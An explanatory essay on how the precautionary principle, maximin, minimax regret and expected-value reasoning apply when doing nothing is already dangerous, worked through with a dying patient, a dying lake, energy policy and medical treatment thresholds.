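# The precautionary principle and risky action when the status quo is already dangerous

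## What does the precautionary principle say about doing nothing?

The precautionary principle is a family of rules in environmental law, public health and the ethics of risk that call for guarding against grave harm before science has proved that the harm will come. Regulators mostly apply it to new things, such as chemicals, crops or power plants, and they tend to assume that doing without them is the safe course.

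A patient has a disease that will probably kill her within a year. A surgeon offers an operation that might cure her but might also kill her during surgery. Neither choice is safe. Similar choices arise with untested drugs, proposals to cool the planet artificially and arguments over whether to build machines smarter than people. In each case the status quo (what happens if nobody takes new action) already includes a serious danger. Does precaution count against the operation, in favour of it, or neither?

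### The Rio and Wingspread texts

The precautionary principle has no single authoritative definition. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, cites a count of at least 19 definitions in *The precautionary principle*, a chapter of its report on the energy transition. Two wordings appear most often.

Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992) applies to threats of "serious or irreversible damage". It bars states from using "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason for "postponing cost-effective measures to prevent environmental degradation".

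Around 35 scientists, lawyers, policy makers and environmentalists wrote the Wingspread statement on the precautionary principle in January 1998, at the Wingspread conference centre in Racine, Wisconsin. *The Precautionary Principle* (Raffensperger, Tickner and colleagues, 1998) printed it in full. Under the statement, people should take precautionary measures when an activity threatens human health or the environment, "even if some cause and effect relationships are not fully established scientifically", and the burden of proof falls on "the proponent of an activity, rather than the public".

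Under Rio, uncertainty is not a valid reason to delay cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Wingspread creates a duty to act against any threat of harm and puts the burden of proof on the proponent of the harmful activity. The two texts support the same action in most environmental disputes, where the precaution is to restrict the dangerous activity. They differ when the dangerous activity is itself a remedy. Rio's reasoning would not allow the patient's doctors to put off treatment merely because they are unsure the disease will kill her, while Wingspread's would treat the surgeon as the proponent of a harmful activity, who has to make the case for operating.

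To meet that burden, the proponent has to show safety up to some threshold, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, and the real argument is about where the threshold lies. Critics sometimes take the burden to be absolute proof of safety, which nobody could supply, but the article calls this a misconception. The fact sheet that Raffensperger and colleagues published with the Wingspread text sets a still looser standard, under which proponents show that a technology is "safe or necessary" and that no better alternative exists. The surgeon may well be able to show that her operation is necessary, even though she cannot show that it is safe.

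Putting the burden on the proponent also has a practical benefit, because it gives companies a motive to study whether their products are safe. If a product counts as safe until someone proves otherwise, its maker has a motive not to look for risks. The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) noted that many countries already put the burden on companies for drugs, pesticides and food additives, which need approval before sale, but it declined to make this a general rule.

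### Risk, uncertainty and expected value

Decision theorists distinguish three states of knowledge that people conflate in ordinary speech. Under *risk*, people know the possible outcomes and can assign each a probability. Under *uncertainty*, they know the outcomes but have no meaningful or precise probabilities. Under *ignorance*, they do not even know all the outcomes. An operation with thousands of recorded cases falls under risk. A new variant with a handful of cases is closer to uncertainty, and a treatment no human has ever received may also involve ignorance.

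The standard tool for decisions under risk is expected value, the average of the possible outcomes' values weighted by their probabilities. The legal scholar Christopher Stone (2001), in *Is There a Precautionary Principle?*, illustrates it with a house worth $200,000 on a hillside prone to fires. The expected loss from fire might be $200 a year, as it would be with a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of losing the whole house. The owner might still pay $250 a year to eliminate the danger. The extra $50 reflects risk aversion, a preference for a sure result over a gamble with the same expected value. Much everyday precaution is of this kind.

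Suppose that 60 of every 100 people with the patient's disease die of it within the year, and that the operation kills 10 of every 100 who have it and cures the rest. (These numbers are invented, and more favorable than most real ones.) The 60 percent is the *background risk*, the danger that existed before anyone proposed an operation. The 10 percent is the *added risk*, the chance that the remedy itself causes the disaster. If survival counts as 1 and death as 0, refusing the operation has an expected value of 0.4 and having it has an expected value of 0.9. A safety reviewer who looked only at the operation might well want to stop it because it kills one patient in ten.

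These calculations need numbers, and the principle's supporters care most about cases where numbers are missing. As Stone points out, new technologies have no accident record, and experts asked for estimates often disagree about everything, including what the worst case is. Decision theory has rules that work without probabilities, including maximin and minimax regret. Maximin picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Minimax regret picks the option whose largest shortfall from the best available choice is smallest.

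### Sunstein's objection

The best-known attack on the principle comes from another legal scholar, Cass Sunstein. In *The Paralyzing Principle*, Sunstein (2002) calls weak versions such as Rio "unobjectionable and important". He objects to a strong version, which requires regulators to step in whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost high. He grants that the risk must have some minimal scientific plausibility, but argues that every option in almost every decision carries such risks, so the strong principle rules out regulating, not regulating, and everything in between.

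One of Sunstein's examples is arsenic in drinking water. The Clinton administration wanted to cut the American limit from 50 parts per billion to 10. In the worst case, the old limit was killing over 100 people a year. But the Environmental Protection Agency worried that the expense of a stricter limit would push people off local water systems and onto private wells, which have high levels of contamination. The stricter limit would also cost over $200 million a year, and some researchers think that costly regulation kills people indirectly by making them poorer. Sunstein gives estimates of one death for every $7 million, $15 million or $50 million spent. At those rates the arsenic rule would cause roughly 29, 13 or 4 deaths a year, and it might save as few as six lives. Sunstein does not vouch for any of these figures, and he says that the link between income and health is disputed. His argument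 doesn't require the figures to be right, because a plausible harm is enough to trigger the strong principle, and both limits could plausibly cause harm.

Many people feel that the principle gives them guidance, and Sunstein attributes this partly to loss aversion. People measure losses from their current situation, so a new harm matters much more to them than a benefit that never arrives. He also points to a common belief that nature is kind and that danger comes from human meddling. Each of these makes the status quo look safer than it is. Even when a patient's disease is obvious, people easily miss the deaths that an unapproved drug would have prevented, because nobody can identify the people it would have saved.

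### The reply from weaker versions

Defenders answer that hardly anyone holds the version of the principle that Sunstein attacks. The economist Alan Randall, whose reply the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, finds two hidden assumptions in the objection. One is that any risk triggers the principle, although most versions apply only to severe risks. The other is that the dangers of acting and not acting are usually about equal, although the historical record suggests otherwise.

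There is some evidence for Randall's second point. The OECD chapter *The PP as a regulatory approach* ("PP" means the precautionary principle), also in the energy report, cites a study by Hansen and Tickner of 88 cases in which authorities had supposedly taken needless precautions. Only four had led to unnecessary measures. This counts against the idea that regulators constantly overreact, but it is weaker evidence about cases like the patient's. The chapter cautions that the size of such errors may matter more than their frequency, since a few technological choices could have very large consequences.

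The philosopher Daniel Steel replies more constructively that a usable version of the principle has to specify a harm, a standard of evidence and a precaution, all in proportion to one another. Proportion includes consistency, so a version may not recommend a precaution that it also recommends against. The rule "avoid anything that could possibly kill you" fails this test for the patient, because it rules out both the operation and refusing it. The rule "avoid anything more likely than not to kill you" passes, because it rules out refusing, which carries a 60 percent risk of death, but allows the operation, which carries a 10 percent risk.

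So the weaker principle avoids paralysis, but in the patient's case it adds little to the comparison of 60 percent with 10 percent. If the operation killed 55 percent of patients, the "more likely than not" rule would again forbid both options. Raising the threshold to 58 percent would give an answer, but there would be no other reason to choose that number.

The official texts at least require a comparison of action with inaction. Wingspread calls for an examination of "the full range of alternatives, including no action". "No action" may have been meant as the clean option, such as not building a factory, but the wording requires people to examine it rather than assume it is harmless. Tickner, writing alongside the statement, insisted that "not acting is a decision". The European Commission went further by requiring officials to compare the likely consequences of action and inaction. It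 also said that precautionary measures must not aim at zero risk and must bring "an overall advantage" in reducing risks to an acceptable level. Even so, critics cited by the OECD complain that the Commission never dealt with trade-offs between risks. The Commission gave officials little help in weighing the consequences it told them to compare.

### Which choice is the precautionary one?

Energy policy raises this difficulty on a much larger scale, because a country that gives up nuclear power may burn more coal and gas instead. Nuclear power stations can fail catastrophically, and their waste stays dangerous for a very long time. Opponents of nuclear power appealed to the precautionary principle in the early 1990s, and the industry did slow down. In the 32 years before the Chernobyl accident of 1986, 409 reactors opened, compared with 194 in the three decades after it.

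The OECD therefore thinks that regulators overseeing the energy transition should ask "what the actual precautionary choice would be", rather than the old question of whether a technology is risky enough to ban. They should judge low-carbon technologies against the massive harm from climate change, which the OECD considers practically certain, and a small chance of total disaster, rather than against an imaginary baseline of zero risk. In most cases, the precautionary choice would then be to use the technology with safeguards. This applies only if there is a credible claim that the technology can make a real contribution against climate change. If its potential harm is large, the OECD says regulators should introduce it gradually and watch it closely.

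The change of baseline seems right, but the chapter compares the whole climate crisis with the safety concerns of any individual installation, and no single reactor would end the crisis. The fair comparison is between the danger a reactor adds and the climate danger it would remove, which is small for one plant and larger for a whole programme of them. The patient's operation is a simpler case because, if it works, it removes all of her background risk. Most remedies remove only part of the background risk, and a large background risk does not justify a remedy that barely reduces it.

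### Three ways to reverse the principle

Stone had already seen that tilting the burden of proof in favour of the environment does not help when both sides are arguing for protecting the environment. For example, some engineers propose to clean up oil spills and nuclear waste with microbes. The microbes might escape and do damage, but the untreated waste is already doing damage. People who say that a dangerous status quo "reverses" the precautionary principle could mean any of three things.

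People who use the principle to argue against doing nothing may mean that the burden of proof shifts to those who would delay. Someone who tells a patient to wait for a risky operation must then show that waiting is safe enough or that something better is on its way. If the evidence is too thin to show either, the case for waiting fails. But the advocates of waiting might meet their burden, for instance by showing that a much safer technique will be ready next month, so shifting the burden doesn't by itself justify the operation. The Rio Declaration gives this shift some support, since it bars scientific doubt as an excuse for postponement. But it protects only cost-effective measures, and supporters of a measure that might itself cause the disaster have to show that it is cost-effective.

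Others hold that the principle gives no verdict. Sunstein concludes this about the strong version, and some carefully drafted rules have the same result. The philosopher Martin Peterson once formulated the principle as an instruction to rule out any option with a non-zero chance of an outcome below some fixed level. If that level is death, a patient who might die with or without treatment has no options left. Nassim Taleb and colleagues, whom the OECD quotes, reserve the principle for threats of ruin and want people to modify their choices until ruin is no longer possible. That is sound advice when such a choice exists, but otherwise the decision has to rest on something else, such as expected value.

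The boldest claim is that the risky remedy is the precaution, so a cautious person would choose the operation. The OECD makes a similar claim about low-carbon energy. This claim needs more evidence than either of the others, because its defenders have to show that the remedy removes more danger than it adds and that no safer remedy would achieve the same result in time.

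## What do rules without probabilities recommend when every option is dangerous?

We normally need probabilities to weigh the danger a remedy removes against the danger it adds, but nobody may have them for a new remedy. The decision rules maximin and minimax regret require only a list of possible outcomes and a judgement of how bad each would be. However, the two rules can recommend opposite choices about the same danger, and they may fail to favour either option when both could end in the same catastrophe.

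### The dying lake

Hansson (1997), in *The Limits of Precaution*, examines maximin as a formal version of the precautionary principle. One of his examples, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, is a lake that seems to be dying for reasons nobody fully understands. Its managers can add large amounts of iron acetate or do nothing, and scientists hold three opinions about what will happen:

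- Treatment works: the additive will save the lake, which will otherwise die.
- The lake recovers: it will repair itself with or without the additive.
- The lake is doomed: it will die with or without the additive.

Everyone agrees that the additive would harm land animals that drink from the lake, though this would be less serious than losing the lake. Suppose the death of the lake counts as −12 and the harm to the animals as −5. If the managers add it and the lake dies anyway, both losses occur, for a total of −17.

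| | Treatment works | Lake recovers | Lake is doomed | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add iron acetate | −5 | −5 | −17 | −17 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 | −12 |

Since −12 is better than −17, maximin tells the managers to do nothing.

Minimax regret instead compares how far each choice falls short of the best choice in each scenario. If treatment works, treating is best, at −5, and doing nothing scores −12, a regret of 7. If the lake recovers or is doomed, doing nothing is best, and treating has a regret of 5 because it harms the animals for no benefit.

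| | Treatment works | Lake recovers | Lake is doomed | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add iron acetate | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Do nothing | 7 | 0 | 0 | 7 |

Since 5 is smaller than 7, minimax regret tells the managers to treat.

If the managers had probabilities, they could decide by expected value. Let *p* be the probability that treatment works. The additive costs 5 for certain and saves 12 with probability *p*, so treating is better when 12*p* is more than 5, which means *p* is above 5/12, or about 42 percent. The managers wouldn't need to know how the remaining probability divides between a lake that recovers on its own and a lake that is doomed, because the additive achieves nothing in either case.

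### The case for each rule

Hansson holds that taking precautions means avoiding bad outcomes, above all the worst ones. Treating the lake could turn out worse than doing nothing ever could, so on this view doing nothing is the precautionary choice. This is a fair account of what many people mean by precaution, but it is less clear that the managers should want this kind of precaution, since they may lose a lake they could have saved.

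Chisholm and Clarke (1993), in *Natural resource management and the Precautionary Principle*, prefer minimax regret. According to the encyclopedia's summary, they like the rule because it gives some weight to forgone benefits and can recommend a precaution that might not work, if the damage without it would be large enough.

Clarke, one of the two, later put the argument in general form. *Classical decision rules and adaptation to climate change* (Clarke 2008) considers a catastrophe that would cost *L* and a remedy that costs *C* and might fail. The maximum regret from acting is *C*, the money wasted on the remedy. The maximum regret from not acting is *L* − *C*, the loss minus the money saved. Minimax regret therefore recommends acting whenever *L* is more than 2*C*. The lake example narrowly meets this condition, since *L* is 12 and 2*C* is 10.

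Maximin never recommends a remedy that might fail, however little harm it does. If the additive did harm worth only 0.01, the worst outcome of treating the lake would be −12.01, and maximin would still recommend leaving the lake alone. The managers would then let the lake die to avoid the chance of a trivial extra loss. Clarke says that this is not sensible, and it is hard to disagree.

Maximin's recommendation also depends on the opinion that the lake is doomed. Without that opinion, the worst outcomes are −5 for treating and −12 for doing nothing, so maximin recommends treatment. The managers therefore have to decide whether the most pessimistic scientists are credible enough to count. Hansson accepts that precaution depends on such judgements. He says people have to exclude far-fetched scenarios, and that a principled cutoff is difficult to find.

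When a remedy is certain to work, maximin can even favor more aggressive action than minimax regret does. Dominitz and Manski (2026), in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, discuss a clinician who must choose between watching a patient who may be ill and treating her aggressively. Suppose, with invented numbers, that treatment always deals with the disease but has side effects, so it is worth 0.7, while watching is worth 1 if she is healthy and 0 if she is ill. The clinician knows only that the chance of illness is between 5 and 40 percent. At worst, watching has an expected value of 0.6, so maximin recommends treatment. Minimax regret recommends watching, because watching is at most 0.1 worse than treating (if the chance of illness is 40 percent), while treating could be 0.25 worse than watching (if it is 5 percent).

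Dominitz and Manski also try to allow for degrees of possibility. They give each scenario a weight from 0 to 1 for how possible it is, and unlike probabilities, these weights need not add up to 1. Suppose the managers give full weight to a lake that recovers and to a doomed lake, but a lower weight to the scenario in which treatment works. The regret of doing nothing is then 7 times that lower weight, and minimax regret recommends treatment only if the weight is above 5/7.

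They find that weighted regret always meets three basic requirements for a reasonable rule, and that weighted maximin can fail them. For example, a scenario with a weight of 0 scores 0 for every option. If all the outcomes in the possible scenarios have positive values, this impossible scenario becomes the worst case for every option, and all the options tie under weighted maximin. The decision maker still has to choose the weights, though, and scientists who disagree about whether the lake is doomed will probably disagree about the weights too.

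### Two weaknesses of regret

Minimax regret gives the more sensible answer for the lake, but one problem with it is that it ignores how likely the remedy is to help. It recommends treatment when *L* is more than 2*C*, which is the same condition that expected value would give if the remedy had a 50 percent chance of averting the loss. If the managers learned that the additive had only a 5 percent chance of saving the lake, expected value would recommend stopping, but minimax regret would still recommend treatment.

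The other is that its advice can change when someone adds an option that nobody takes. Suppose the managers could also dig a replacement lake, at a cost of 8 whatever happens to the old one. The largest regret from treating rises to 9, because managers who treated a doomed lake and lost 17 could have lost only 8 by digging. The largest regret from digging is 8, for the case where the old lake recovers and the digging was unnecessary. The largest regret from doing nothing is still 7, so the rule now recommends doing nothing, although the managers have learned nothing about the additive or the lake.

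This breaks the condition that an acceptable option should remain acceptable when other options are removed. Stewart (2025), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, calls that condition perhaps the most central of its kind in the abstract theory of choice. Minimax regret allows the managers to do nothing when they can dig, but not when they can't.

Chisholm and Clarke recommended looking for "dual purpose" policies, which do good even if the catastrophe never comes. Clarke's example is planting trees to protect wildlife from climate change, because the trees also help farmers by reducing salt in the soil. If the side benefit *B* arrives whatever happens, it reduces the remedy's net cost to *C* − *B*, and minimax regret recommends acting when *L* is more than 2(*C* − *B*). But if the benefit arrives only when there is no catastrophe, it may not affect the recommendation, because the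 largest regret does not occur in that case. Clarke concludes that without probabilities it is difficult to find a classical rule that gives such policies the credit they deserve.

### When maximin makes sense

Maximin looks much better if the managers can dig a new lake. It then recommends digging, which guarantees them a lake and limits their loss to 8.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner has tried to say when maximin is reasonable, using conditions from John Rawls. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists four: people cannot know the probabilities, or can only guess at them; they care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees; the options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes; and the outcomes in question are realistic. Together, these conditions imply that the guaranteed minimum is itself acceptable.

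Gardiner's everyday example is insurance. A homeowner cares far less about saving the premium than about keeping her house.

The original choice about the lake fails Gardiner's test because the managers care a great deal about gains above the minimum. Maximin guarantees them only −12, the death of the lake, which they hope to prevent. The choice facing the patient with a deadly disease fails for the same reason. Refusing the operation guarantees her nothing better than death from the disease, and she cares about living longer. The insurance example would fail too if the insurer might go bankrupt. The homeowner's worst outcome would then be to lose both the house and the premium, so under maximin she would not insure.

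Gardiner's conditions therefore rule out maximin in most cases where the status quo is already dangerous, but they don't provide a replacement. *There is no core to precaution*, a paper written against Gardiner, expresses doubt that any single decision rule can capture precaution, and argues that a handful of different practices captures it better. Gardiner's condition that outcomes be realistic is less controversial. Hopster notes that several philosophers have similar requirements under different names, including Henry Shue's "anti-paranoia requirement".

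### When both options could end in the same catastrophe

The additive could not kill the lake, but the operation could kill the patient, just as the disease could. If we assume that surgery cures her whenever it doesn't kill her, there are four possibilities.

| | Disease fatal, surgery safe | Disease fatal, surgery fatal | Disease survivable, surgery safe | Disease survivable, surgery fatal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
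| Operate | Lives | Dies | Lives | Dies |
| Refuse | Dies | Dies | Lives | Lives |

The worst outcome of both operating and refusing is death, so maximin ranks them equally. Minimax regret does too, because the largest regret for each is a death that the other choice would have prevented. Refusing leads to such a death if the disease is fatal and the surgery safe, and operating does if the disease is survivable and the surgery fatal.

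A small change can also break ties of this kind. Suppose that surgery is slightly unpleasant even when it goes well. Death after an operation is then slightly worse than death without one, so both rules recommend refusing surgery. They would do so even if the disease killed almost everyone and the surgery almost nobody, because neither rule takes probabilities into account.

Breaking the tie sensibly takes some information about likelihood, though not necessarily a precise probability. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes two reasons for attending to the worst case. People may think bad scenarios deserve extra attention even when the probabilities are clear, or they may lack precise probabilities and decide to act as if the probabilities were unfavorable. The patient can use the second approach if her doctors can at least give ranges. Suppose they say the disease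 kills between 40 and 80 of every 100 patients and the operation kills between 5 and 50. At the worst figure in each range, the disease kills 80 and the operation kills 50, so she should have the operation.

This approach penalizes new treatments, because doctors often know less about them than about the diseases they treat. If the operation were so new that its range ran from 5 to 90, its worst figure would be 90, against 80 for the disease. Under this approach she should then refuse surgery, even though the middle of its range would still be well below the middle of the disease's. Understanding a disease better does not make it less deadly, though supporters of precaution may welcome a penalty for ignorance.

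Martin Peterson has examined a rule that needs even less information. Under this rule, the option less likely to end in catastrophe should be chosen, and options equally likely to end in catastrophe are equally good. To recommend surgery, the patient's doctors would only have to agree that the disease is more likely to kill her than the surgery is.

Peterson thinks that rules like this are incoherent, and Stewart extends his proof to cases where people cannot compare every likelihood or every value. For example, suppose two operations each kill 10 of every 100 patients. The older one leaves 60 disabled and 30 healthy, while the newer one leaves 30 disabled and 60 healthy. Anyone would choose the newer one, but the rule treats them as equal because the chance of death is the same. Stewart concedes that a defender might drop the part of the rule about equal chances and let other considerations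 decide, but proves another result against a version without that part. These objections apply to rules that consider only the chance of catastrophe, and they don't rule out using relative likelihood to break the patient's tie.

### The argument from ruin

The strictest version of the principle gives the chance of catastrophe priority over everything else. In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) apply the principle only to ruin, meaning irreversible destruction that spreads through a whole system, such as human extinction. They argue that it doesn't cover small amounts of nuclear power, because an accident would do local damage, but does cover genetically modified crops, because the crops can spread uncontrollably and everyone eats them. It would not cover the patient's operation, because it could kill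 only her.

Taleb and colleagues give two main arguments for avoiding ruin at all costs. One is that small risks add up when they are repeated. Someone who takes a one-in-ten-thousand risk of ruin 10,000 times has about a 63 percent chance of ruin, and someone who takes it 50,000 times has a chance of over 99 percent. Taleb and colleagues reject the defense that the risk will be taken only once, because if one such risk is reasonable, the next one will be too.

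This is a good argument against taking such risks repeatedly. It is weaker against a remedy, because a successful remedy removes the reason for taking the next risk. It also counts against a dangerous status quo, since living with a small chance of ruin every year is itself a repeated risk. Taleb and colleagues would answer that the Earth has survived billions of years of natural variation, so people can treat many natural risks as practically zero. That record is reassuring about old dangers, but it provides little evidence about dangers that people have created recently.

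The other argument is about the size of the harm. Taleb and colleagues count ruin as an infinite harm because it lasts forever. Any chance of ruin, however small, then has an infinite expected harm, which no finite benefit can outweigh. This gives a clear answer when only one option risks ruin. When both do, the expected harm of each is infinite, so the calculation ranks a one-in-a-million chance of extinction equally with a 99 percent chance. This tie is stranger than maximin's because people may know the probabilities and still be unable to use them.

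The rule could be changed to favor whichever option makes ruin least likely, but it would then sometimes recommend the risky remedy that the original rule was meant to forbid. It would also put even the smallest reduction in the chance of ruin ahead of everything else people value. *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* (Stefánsson 2018) proves that the principle is difficult to reconcile with any trade-off between catastrophic risks and ordinary goods.

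Munthe (2019) argues in *The Black Hole Challenge* that without such trade-offs, if the reasons for avoiding an ultimate harm are practically unlimited, each such harm can take up all of a society's time and money. There would never be a good moment to stop studying the risk and decide. Delay also has drawbacks, because the studies create risks of their own and benefits come late. One solution he considers is that when some option is "good enough", people should be willing to give up much more to avoid or investigate anything riskier. On that view, the case for further delay is weaker when the status quo is terrible and no other option is good enough either. This is close to Gardiner's idea that caution needs an acceptable minimum to fall back on.

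Taleb and colleagues consider cases where the existing danger might itself be ruinous. They warn that people often mistake local harm for ruin and overreact, like a patient who has dangerous surgery for a benign growth. Even when the threat is real, adding an intervention may create a new threat to the whole system, so they advise removing the cause of the danger rather than adding anything. They similarly reject the claim that the world needs genetically modified crops to prevent famine, comparing it to urging people to play Russian roulette to escape poverty. They attribute hunger to bad economic and agricultural policy, and say the United States could feed many people by turning less corn into fuel.

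Looking for a cause to remove before adding a new risk is sensible advice, and it largely settles the case of famine. If people can prevent hunger by safer means, the risky remedy is unnecessary, and there is no need to argue about infinite harm. But some dangers have no cause that people can remove. Munthe's example is a large meteorite that will hit the Earth if nobody acts.

Read, one of Taleb's co-authors, allows more room for comparing dangers. In *How to think responsibly about the climate crisis, via precautionary reasoning*, he points out that staying at home forever to avoid being run over would not be cautious, because a lack of exercise brings serious dangers too. He wants people to ask what is cautious on balance, though he doubts that calculation can settle most such questions. He adds that people should try to reduce their future exposure to dangerous uncertainty. That would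 count in favor of a remedy that ended a long-running danger, and against one that left people depending on something they did not understand.

The best reason to be suspicious of new interventions may be that their surprises tend to be bad. Dominitz and Manski add a "none of the above" scenario to their theory to account for this. In that scenario, people don't know the outcomes but can set limits on how much better or worse one option might be than another. If the surprises are likely to be much worse for the new option, the precautionary choice is the familiar one. In climate policy, however, Dominitz and Manski suggest that rapid emissions cuts may be the safe option and gradual cuts may be the option open to unpleasant surprises. If either option could turn out much worse than the other in unforeseen ways, and people give that possibility enough weight, the version of their theory that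 adds up weighted outcomes cannot rank the two.

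## When does a risky remedy beat a dangerous status quo?

Maximin and minimax regret leave the patient's choice tied because she could die either way. If her doctors can give even rough probabilities, a short calculation breaks the tie. The calculation uses the added risk *r*, the removable background risk *b*, and the chance of success *s*. Here *b* is the part of the existing danger that the remedy would remove if it worked, and *s* is the chance that the remedy removes *b*, given that it doesn't cause the disaster.

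### The survival test

The patient's operation cured everyone it didn't kill. Suppose instead that it cures only some of the patients who survive it, and that the disease kills 50 of every 100 patients who refuse treatment. The operation kills 20 of every 100 patients and cures 40 percent of the remaining 80, or 32 patients. The other 48 are as ill as before, and half of them, 24 patients, survive the disease. So 56 of every 100 patients survive with the operation, compared with 50 without it. These numbers are invented, like those in the patient's other examples.

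In general, a patient who refuses survives with probability 1 − *b*. A patient who accepts has to survive the operation first, with probability 1 − *r*. After that, the disease threatens her only if the operation failed to cure her, so her remaining risk is (1 − *s*)*b*. Her overall chance of survival is

(1 − *r*)(1 − (1 − *s*)*b*).

The second bracket equals 1 − *b* + *sb*. The remedy therefore raises survival when (1 − *r*)(1 − *b* + *sb*) is more than 1 − *b*, which rearranges to

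*r* < *sb* / (1 − *b* + *sb*).

The table shows how much added risk this allows for a remedy with a 40 percent chance of success.

| Removable risk (*b*) | Survival without the remedy | Survival if the remedy were harmless | Limit on added risk (*r*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 97% | about 2% |
| 50% | 50% | 70% | 29% |
| 90% | 10% | 46% | 78% |

If the remedy always works when it doesn't kill, *s* is 1 and the limit is *b*. This is why comparing 60 percent with 10 percent was enough in the patient's original case.

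The 78 percent in the last row is correct, even though a harmless version of the remedy would save only 36 of every 100 patients, because about 70 of the 78 patients killed by such an operation would have died of the disease anyway. The test assumes that only the overall chance of survival matters, which a risk-averse person may reject.

Doctors use a similar test. Pauker and Kassirer introduced it to medicine in 1975, according to *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?*, a study of malaria care in Burkina Faso. Their treatment threshold is the probability of disease above which treatment does more good than harm. If treating a sick patient does nine times as much good as treating a healthy one does harm, the threshold is 10 percent. According to *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*, doctors may treat malaria even when it isn't very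 probable, because it can kill and needs quick action, but they want to be nearly certain of cancer before they give toxic chemotherapy.

*The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) derives a version for patients whom doctors already know to be at risk. Under this version, doctors should treat when the untreated risk is greater than the harm from treatment divided by the proportion of the risk that treatment removes, or, in the notation used here, when *r* is below *sb*. For a removable risk of 5 percent, the limit on *r* is still about 2 percent, but for a removable risk of 50 percent, it is 20 percent instead of 29. The formula is stricter because it counts every harm from treatment in full. That makes sense for the paper's example of anticoagulants, which prevent blood clots but cause bleeding, because one patient can have both a clot and a bleed. But when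 both harms are death, the formula counts some patients twice.

### Danger that the remedy cannot remove

Suppose the patient also has a heart condition that might kill her this year, and the operation does nothing for it. Call this risk *u*, and assume that it is independent of the disease and the operation. To survive, she now has to escape the heart condition as well, whichever choice she makes:

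- If she refuses, her chance of survival is (1 − *u*)(1 − *b*).
- If she has the operation, it is (1 − *u*)(1 − *r*)(1 − (1 − *s*)*b*).

The factor 1 − *u* multiplies both sides, so it cancels and leaves the original test unchanged.

A high total risk therefore justifies a risky remedy only if the remedy targets the source of that risk. Suppose two patients each have a 90 percent chance of dying. All of the first patient's risk comes from a disease that an operation can treat. The second patient has only a 5 percent risk from the disease, and the rest comes from her heart. The operation has a 10 percent chance of killing the patient and, if she survives it, a 40 percent chance of curing the disease. It would raise the first patient's chance of survival from 10 percent to about 41 percent, but lower the second patient's from 10 percent to about 9 percent.

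People find this kind of multiplication difficult. In *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025) asked participants to divide an imaginary $100 million among three independent threats to humanity, to maximize the chance of surviving all of them. Participants sensibly gave more to threats that money could reduce more, but they spread the money too evenly and gave too little to the threats humanity was least likely to survive.

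For example, suppose humanity has a 4 percent chance of surviving one threat and a 40 percent chance of surviving another. Raising the 4 percent to 9 percent is better than raising the 40 percent to 80 percent, because it more than doubles the chance of surviving both, to 3.6 percent, while the larger increase only doubles it, to 3.2 percent. None of these projects could itself cause a disaster, so the experiments don't show how people would judge a risky remedy, but they do suggest that people's intuitions about combined survival chances are unreliable.

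In medicine, the sickest patients are sometimes not the best candidates for treatment. *Competing risk and heterogeneity of treatment effect in clinical trials* (Kent, Alsheikh-Ali and Hayward, 2008) discusses implanted defibrillators, which can prevent sudden death from an abnormal heart rhythm but can't help a heart that is too weak to pump. Among low-risk patients with heart failure, sudden deaths outnumber deaths from pump failure by about 7 to 1. Among very high-risk patients, pump failure causes twice as many deaths as abnormal rhythms do. If a defibrillator prevents 75 percent of sudden deaths, as Kent and colleagues assume, it prevents about two-thirds of deaths from the two causes combined in the low-risk group, but only a quarter in the very high-risk group.

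In one large trial, defibrillators reduced deaths over two years by 31 percent overall, but they did not appear to reduce deaths among the patients at lowest or highest risk. Subgroup results are less reliable than whole-trial results, but these are what we would expect, because low-risk patients have little danger to remove and much of the danger to high-risk patients comes from causes the device can't treat.

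The other danger cancels only if everything is measured by survival to the same date. Kent and colleagues also consider chemotherapy that reduces deaths from breast cancer by 15 percent but seriously harms 15 of every 1,000 patients over ten years. Among women with a 25 percent risk of dying from the cancer and no other danger, doctors would have to treat 44 to prevent one bad outcome on balance. If the women also had a 50 percent risk of dying from something else, the number would rise to 267. The other danger doesn't cancel here because the calculation counts the harm from chemotherapy in full, while only women who escape other causes of death can benefit.

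A risk that a remedy can't remove weakens the case for it when the remedy's harm comes early and its benefit comes late. Such a risk can strengthen the case when the benefit comes first, as with a painkiller that helps a dying patient today but damages the liver after ten years. The case is also weaker if the patient's other illnesses make the treatment more dangerous. If those illnesses doubled the harm from chemotherapy for the women with a 50 percent risk from other causes, treatment would hurt more of them than it helped.

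Even when a risk we cannot remove affects both options equally, it reduces the gain from choosing the better one. For example, an operation might raise a patient's chance of survival from 50 to 56 percent. If the patient also has an independent 50 percent risk of dying from something else, the operation raises their overall chance of survival only from 25 to 28 percent. The operation is still the better choice, but it is worth less money and trouble. Thorstad (2024) argues in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that people who ignore other dangers overestimate the value of reducing any single threat to humanity.

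### Comparison with the best alternative

The test compares the remedy with doing nothing, but there are usually other options. Suppose the patient with a 50 percent risk could instead have a milder treatment that has a 20 percent chance of success and kills 1 percent of patients. Her chance of survival would be 0.99 × 0.6, or 59.4 percent, compared with 56 percent for the operation and 50 percent for doing nothing. The operation would therefore be the wrong choice, even though it passes the test.

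The operation is now the best option only if it gives the patient more than a 59.4 percent chance. It would give 70 percent if it were harmless, so its added risk has to be below about 15 percent, rather than 29 percent. The extra option gives the patient something better than either the operation or doing nothing, but it doesn't change how those two compare, whereas under minimax regret it does.

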